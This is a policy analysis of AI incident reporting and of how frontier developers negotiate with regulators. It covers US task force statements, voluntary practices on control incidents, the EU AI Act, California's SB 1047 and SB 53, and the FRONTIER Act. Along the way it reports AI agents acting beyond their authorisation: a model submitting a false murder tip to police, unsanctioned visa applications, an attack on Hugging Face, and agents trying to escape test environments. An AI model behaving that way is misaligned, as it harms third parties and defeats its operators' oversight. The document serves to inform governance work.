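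The August testing framework did not close the gap in federal rules because its final version, according to Axios, had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Congress had not decided what counts as an incident or who should investigate one. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reported, but it would not cover developers that do not sell to the military. Australia plans AI safety legislation in 2027, and Britain has no reporting duty specific to frontier AI.

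### Does the statement of 9 October have a legal basis?

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the visa applications and other unsanctioned uses of websites, some of them run by public agencies. The same day, the task force responded that companies had to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A spokesman for the FTC, whose chairman is a vice chair of the task force, wrote that the process was "not optional", as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

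The statement does not seem to rest on a specific law. It called reporting a national security responsibility, and the published accounts cite no statute. It warned that officials would not tolerate late reports but named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the report of the requirement did not say how officials would check compliance.

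The task force's plans also suggest that the statement did not create a duty to report incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. On 17 October, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration.

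Officials can also use other laws. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, another vice chair, pointed to product liability and corporate responsibility, and said the government would not just wait for companies to report on themselves. Such laws can make a company pay for harm, but they generally don't require it to report an incident by a deadline. Some are also worded for people rather than AI systems. Pennsylvania, for example, punishes "a person" who knowingly gives police false information, and that wording fits poorly when a language model fills in the form.

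Anthropic was under more pressure than its rivals because it had made promises to the Commerce Department in June, and the department could bring back export controls. For other developers, the statement is closer to a warning, though a company that remembers how quickly officials shut down Fable may treat it as an order.

### What the October practices cover

A week later CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. These at least gave companies a definition of a control incident, which occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). A near-miss is an event that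 posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

Three of the practices concern reporting, and they list different information for different recipients:

- **Affected parties** should get a notice, including third parties that were not the final target. Their response teams should also get timelines and transcripts.
- **CISA and law enforcement** should get whatever existing law already requires.
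- **CAISSI and the NSA centre** should get voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses. These should explain what the agent did without permission and why, in addition to which systems it compromised.
- **The public** should get details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

Near-misses are probably the most valuable part of this list. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, the company can report it without admitting harm to anyone, and other developers may have the same weakness. They are also the easiest events to leave out, because there is no victim to complain.

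The definition excludes an agent that attacks someone because a criminal planted instructions in a web page, since that agent counts as instructed. The Mitiga co-founder complained about this, and about advice written for developers when most of the victims were ordinary organisations. Other rules may still treat such an attack as a cybersecurity incident, which makes the gap less serious. But a company has to judge what caused an agent's behaviour before it knows which rule applies, and Anthropic's first account in July shows that this judgement can easily be wrong.

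The practices also call for companies to preserve model weights, logs and reasoning traces after an incident. Investigators need these records, and so would a lawyer suing the company. The National Law Review expects the practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. It also notes that they do not address legal privilege, which can keep some internal investigations out of court. A cautious company may therefore conduct its investigation through lawyers and share less.

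NIST, CAISI's parent institute, plans to update its main guide to incident response and to study what AI incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Leniency in return for information

Aviation regulators have long waived punishment in exchange for information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

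The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can report it within ten days to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation but will usually waive the fine or licence suspension. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

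A simple example shows what leniency buys. Suppose a developer finds an incident that others have a 20% chance of discovering. Reporting it costs the company 10 in penalties and bad press. Hiding it costs 30 if it comes out, or 6 on average, so the company hides it. A government can change this in two ways:

- **Leniency:** It can cut the cost of reporting from 10 to 5. The company reports, but an incident now costs it 5 instead of 6, so it has slightly less reason to prevent the next one.
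- **Harsher penalties for hiding:** It can raise the cost of being caught from 30 to 60, or 12 on average. The company reports at a cost of 10 and has more reason to prevent incidents.

The second option looks better on both counts, but it works only on a company that has already searched for incidents. If a company pays 10 when it finds an incident and little when it doesn't search, it may search less. A government could address this by requiring regular searches and reserving leniency for companies that carry them out.

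Leniency can weaken accountability more than it did in the example. The FAA also waives fines for airlines that report and fix their own violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure before the airline had fixed the problem, and let it keep flying the planes. They made 1,451 more flights before they were inspected. The public learned of it a year later, after FAA inspectors had complained to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

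Anonymity would also work less well in AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only five or six frontier developers, so a report that an agent broke into a health agency would identify the company to anyone who follows the news. The officials who receive the reports would have to promise confidentiality instead, and the public would have to trust them. California already does a mild version of this by exempting incident reports from its public records law, and it will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

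The developers want some protection. In its May slides, the Frontier Model Forum warned against schemes in which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. Protection is reasonable for near-misses and technical weaknesses, which companies would otherwise stop discussing, but it is much harder to justify for incidents with a victim. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). A workable bargain might waive the regulator's fine for a prompt and complete report but preserve the victim's right to be told and to claim compensation.

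### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Some incidents will cross borders between governments that do not trust each other. After a summit in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, CBS News reported. The United States announced the channel on 25 September, along with talks it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

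Such a channel could stop a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident. Chinese officials would have to answer the call and believe the explanation, and US officials might have to reveal something about how the model worked. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

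The larger difficulty is that the two governments can use the channel to share only what they know. Anthropic's agents submitted their first visa application to the State Department in May, and the company did not tell the White House until at least 131 days later. With a similar delay, Chinese officials might detect an intrusion and ask about it before anyone in Washington had heard of it.

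## What changes when a law stands behind the talks?

Developers can bargain with a government before a law exists, while legislators are writing it, or after it passes, over how to comply. The US federal government has no frontier AI safety law and relies on pledges, agreements and emergency powers. In California, developers negotiated over one bill that the governor vetoed and another that he signed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so its officials and developers discuss how to meet duties that already apply.

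### Europe: bargaining under a law

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, to keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its maker from these extra duties.

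The EU's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains in more detail than the Act what counts as a good test or adequate protection. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers, researchers and campaigners, and developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for makers of systemic-risk models.

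Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the legal duties either way, as the news site Arab48 explains. A signatory can show that it complies by pointing to the measures in the code. A company that does not sign has to devise its own methods and convince officials that they are good enough.

This advantage limits how much a code can require. Suppose a developer can prove compliance through the code at a cost of 5, or in its own way at a cost of 8. It will sign even if the code contains extra measures that cost up to 3. Without the Act, it would lose nothing by refusing, and would reject any measure it did not already want.

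OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Its choice suggests that developers sometimes object more to other rules than to safety rules.

The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum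 fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

Developers have reason to take this seriously, because in July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different digital law (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how models are monitored after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models.

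Another set of formal requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, found the office very cooperative in the year before its powers took effect. Companies that talked to officials during that year could therefore make their case informally.

Mondaq describes requests to makers of general-purpose models as legally binding, although these were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about some other AI products, but the Act allows fines for makers of general-purpose models that ignore one or give false or incomplete answers. No American testing agreement gives officials a comparable power.

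By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request does not mean a company has broken the law. By early December, nobody had reported a fine or order against a developer.

Legal power also does not give officials the means to test a model. In September the Commission was still building secure testing environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, etailment reported. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and it can consult a panel of 60 experts. But it probably still needs the developers' help to use any access it demands.

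Companies can also bargain over when a law applies. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The new dates are December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants, and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The EU did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

### California: bargaining over a law

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test some models before release. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered would also have set up a Frontier Model Division, let the state's attorney general enforce the rules and required outside audits from 2028.

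In July of that year Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company wanted developers to choose their own precautions and face penalties if poor ones led to a disaster, rather than have the state prescribe precautions and punish developers before any harm had occurred.

Anthropic got much of what it asked for. The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and limited enforcement before harm occurred, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Another state agency gained the power to set binding rules for private auditors, which Anthropic disliked. But developers would still have had to write safety plans, which courts would have considered when deciding liability for harm. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill could "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks.

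OpenAI opposed the bill even after these changes. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and listed the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 among the steps Washington had already taken. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI was using a pledge to argue against a law, which is one of the dangers the economic models predict.

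Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the amendments Anthropic had negotiated never took effect. In the short run, OpenAI did better by refusing to compromise than Anthropic did by negotiating.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which was much easier on developers. It did not require testing before release or a "kill switch". Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. The bill also required incident reports, protected whistleblowers and let the attorney general seek fines.

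Developers won further concessions late in the process. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators exempted risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally from public disclosure, so state officials would get confidential summaries instead. The bill also stopped cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded more changes.

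OpenAI proposed a different bargain in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if the developer had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it was already working with CAISI, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new. A voluntary agreement with CAISI would have replaced a state law, and the public could not read the agreement's terms. California did not accept the proposal. The final law lets officials recognise an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports.

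Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The Hugging Face attack a month earlier had not triggered any duty under the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

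One technology executive said the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to afford such monitoring, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, so most small companies would escape the cost unless California extended them. The legislature had only days left in its session, and the bills that OpenAI endorsed on 9 September did not include this change.

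Two of those bills dealt with auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explains that SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and that AB 1405 would require auditors to register and be independent. Newsom signed two of the four bills that OpenAI had endorsed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. By the end of the month California had enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, Reuters reported in The Standard. Such rules could help fill the gap in the White House accord, which does not define an independent auditor. But as Lehane describes them, the two bills regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one.

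Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. OpenAI supported that bill and audits in a proposed Massachusetts law. Developers had gotten better terms in New York. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she and the legislature agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

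### Washington: bargaining before a law

The federal government briefly made safety reporting compulsory. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national security, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The requirement was taking effect in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so officials might have had trouble comparing the reports.

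Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, 20 January 2025. Outsiders do not know how many reports officials received or what they learned from them. After the revocation, the government had to negotiate for test results it could previously demand.

The technology industry and the White House tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reported that, after a plan for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, House Republicans considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, then dropped the idea. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

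The White House also lobbied against individual bills. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). By opposing such bills, the federal government weakened the threat of a law that might have helped its own officials in their talks with developers.

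In Congress, each attempt to override state law after the moratorium came with duties for developers.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | Main duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| June 2026 | House discussion draft | Laws on how companies build models, for three years | Safety plans, and audits every six months |
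| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Safety plans, yearly audits and continuous checks on the largest companies |
| November 2026 | Planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | More incident reports, and audits of AI that helps build new AI |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The June 2026 draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would also have given CAISI a permanent basis in law and $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

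Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risks, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a company's size:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents.
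- **Large developers** also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. They would publish a safety plan, and an independent auditor would check every year whether they followed it.
- **Very large developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. A licensed outside body would continuously assess whether their safeguards were good enough, with access to unredacted records at any time.

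The continuous assessment is much stricter than the audits promised in the White House accord. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill lets a developer decide for itself whether a dangerous model's benefits outweigh its risks before releasing it.

The bill would also protect developers from sudden orders like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to explain why and say what the developer must do to get the order lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

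Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have protected Fable, because officials could still have imposed export controls on other grounds, such as foreign spying. Even so, a leading developer could gain considerable legal certainty in exchange for the audits.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would apply only to the few companies building the most capable models. It wanted common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, and clear rules on incident reporting, and it asked Congress to act before the session ended. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said disclosure and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates.

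In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. On 19 November Trahan announced that her rewritten bill would let stricter state laws stand. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

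The new majorities take office in January 2027 and are too small to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto. Republicans who want a law can therefore still bargain over its terms, including how far it overrides state law.

States may move faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, which could pass laws like those in California and Illinois while Congress negotiates.

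### Did developers offer more when a law looked likelier?

Under the legislative-threat model, companies should offer more as a law becomes more probable. This fits well with August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US testing agreements in the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that federal bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute were better placed to handle the most serious risks, and an agreement with the institute strengthened that argument. But the talks had started well before the vote, so the timing may be partly a coincidence.

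Anthropic and OpenAI also faced the same chance that SB 1047 would become law, yet Anthropic negotiated over the bill and OpenAI fought it. A company's response seems to depend not only on the threat of a law but also on what the company believes about the risks, or about its chances of defeating the bill.

The agreements of May 2026 fit less well. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing while the White House was fighting state laws and before Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft. Claude Mythos had just shown how well a model could hack, and officials were working on an executive order. The companies may have been responding to the prospect of that order or to what the model could do.

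OpenAI's change of position has several possible causes. Reuters linked its September appeal to the incidents in which its agents had gone rogue, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Lehane cited the recent jump in capabilities and early evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. But OpenAI had already published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) on 3 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack. The blueprint called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models under a mandatory process, according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The attack came too late to explain the blueprint, though it may explain why OpenAI asked for more in August and September.

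State laws better explain what happened in June. Suppose a national law would cost a developer 30 units. The developer will oppose it if the alternative is no law, but support it if it would replace three state laws that cost 15 each, or 45 in total. By June, California and New York had frontier safety laws and Illinois was advancing one. OpenAI says it wants states to agree on common rules that Congress can later adopt, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

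Trahan's rewrite makes this bargain less attractive, because a developer might have to follow the national law as well as stricter state ones. If OpenAI still supports the bill, that would suggest it wants more than relief from state rules.

OpenAI has also tended to endorse state bills late. It did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, and it endorsed the four California bills of September 2026 after the legislature had passed them. OpenAI could hardly have meant these endorsements to prevent the laws. Late support may still earn some goodwill with the people writing the next law, and it is a smaller concession than supporting a bill that might otherwise fail.

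The White House accord came five weeks before the midterms, and its first deadlines were set a month after Democrats won. Both dates fit the prediction. Trump had ruled out new restrictions, so the signatories had little to fear from him, but they could have been thinking of the next Congress. In August Lehane expected a national law in early 2027. But Trump had his own reason to want an accord before the election, because three-quarters of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

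### Do developers carry out threats to leave?

A company can answer the threat of a law by threatening to leave the market or withhold its products. This should influence a government only if the company would be better off carrying out the threat.

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU passed the law, and OpenAI stayed and signed the code of practice.

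In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI quoted a member of Congress who saw "a real risk" that companies would move elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Moving a head office would not have helped a developer much, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. The bill was vetoed, so nobody found out whether any developer would have withheld a model.

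Opponents made a similar prediction about SB 53. The trade group Chamber of Progress warned that such bills would drive investment and jobs away from California, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. Newsom signed the bill anyway, and no leading developer is known to have left the state or withdrawn a model because of it.

Meta carried out a threat of this kind. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. When the models came out that September, their licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta's main complaint was about using Europeans' data for training, which falls under privacy law rather than the AI Act.

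Money probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI sells subscriptions, so leaving Europe would have cost it paying customers. Meta gave its Llama models away, so withholding one cost it little, and it could keep selling advertisements to Europeans. A government should therefore take a developer's threat to hold back a free or new product more seriously than a threat to abandon a market that already brings in revenue.
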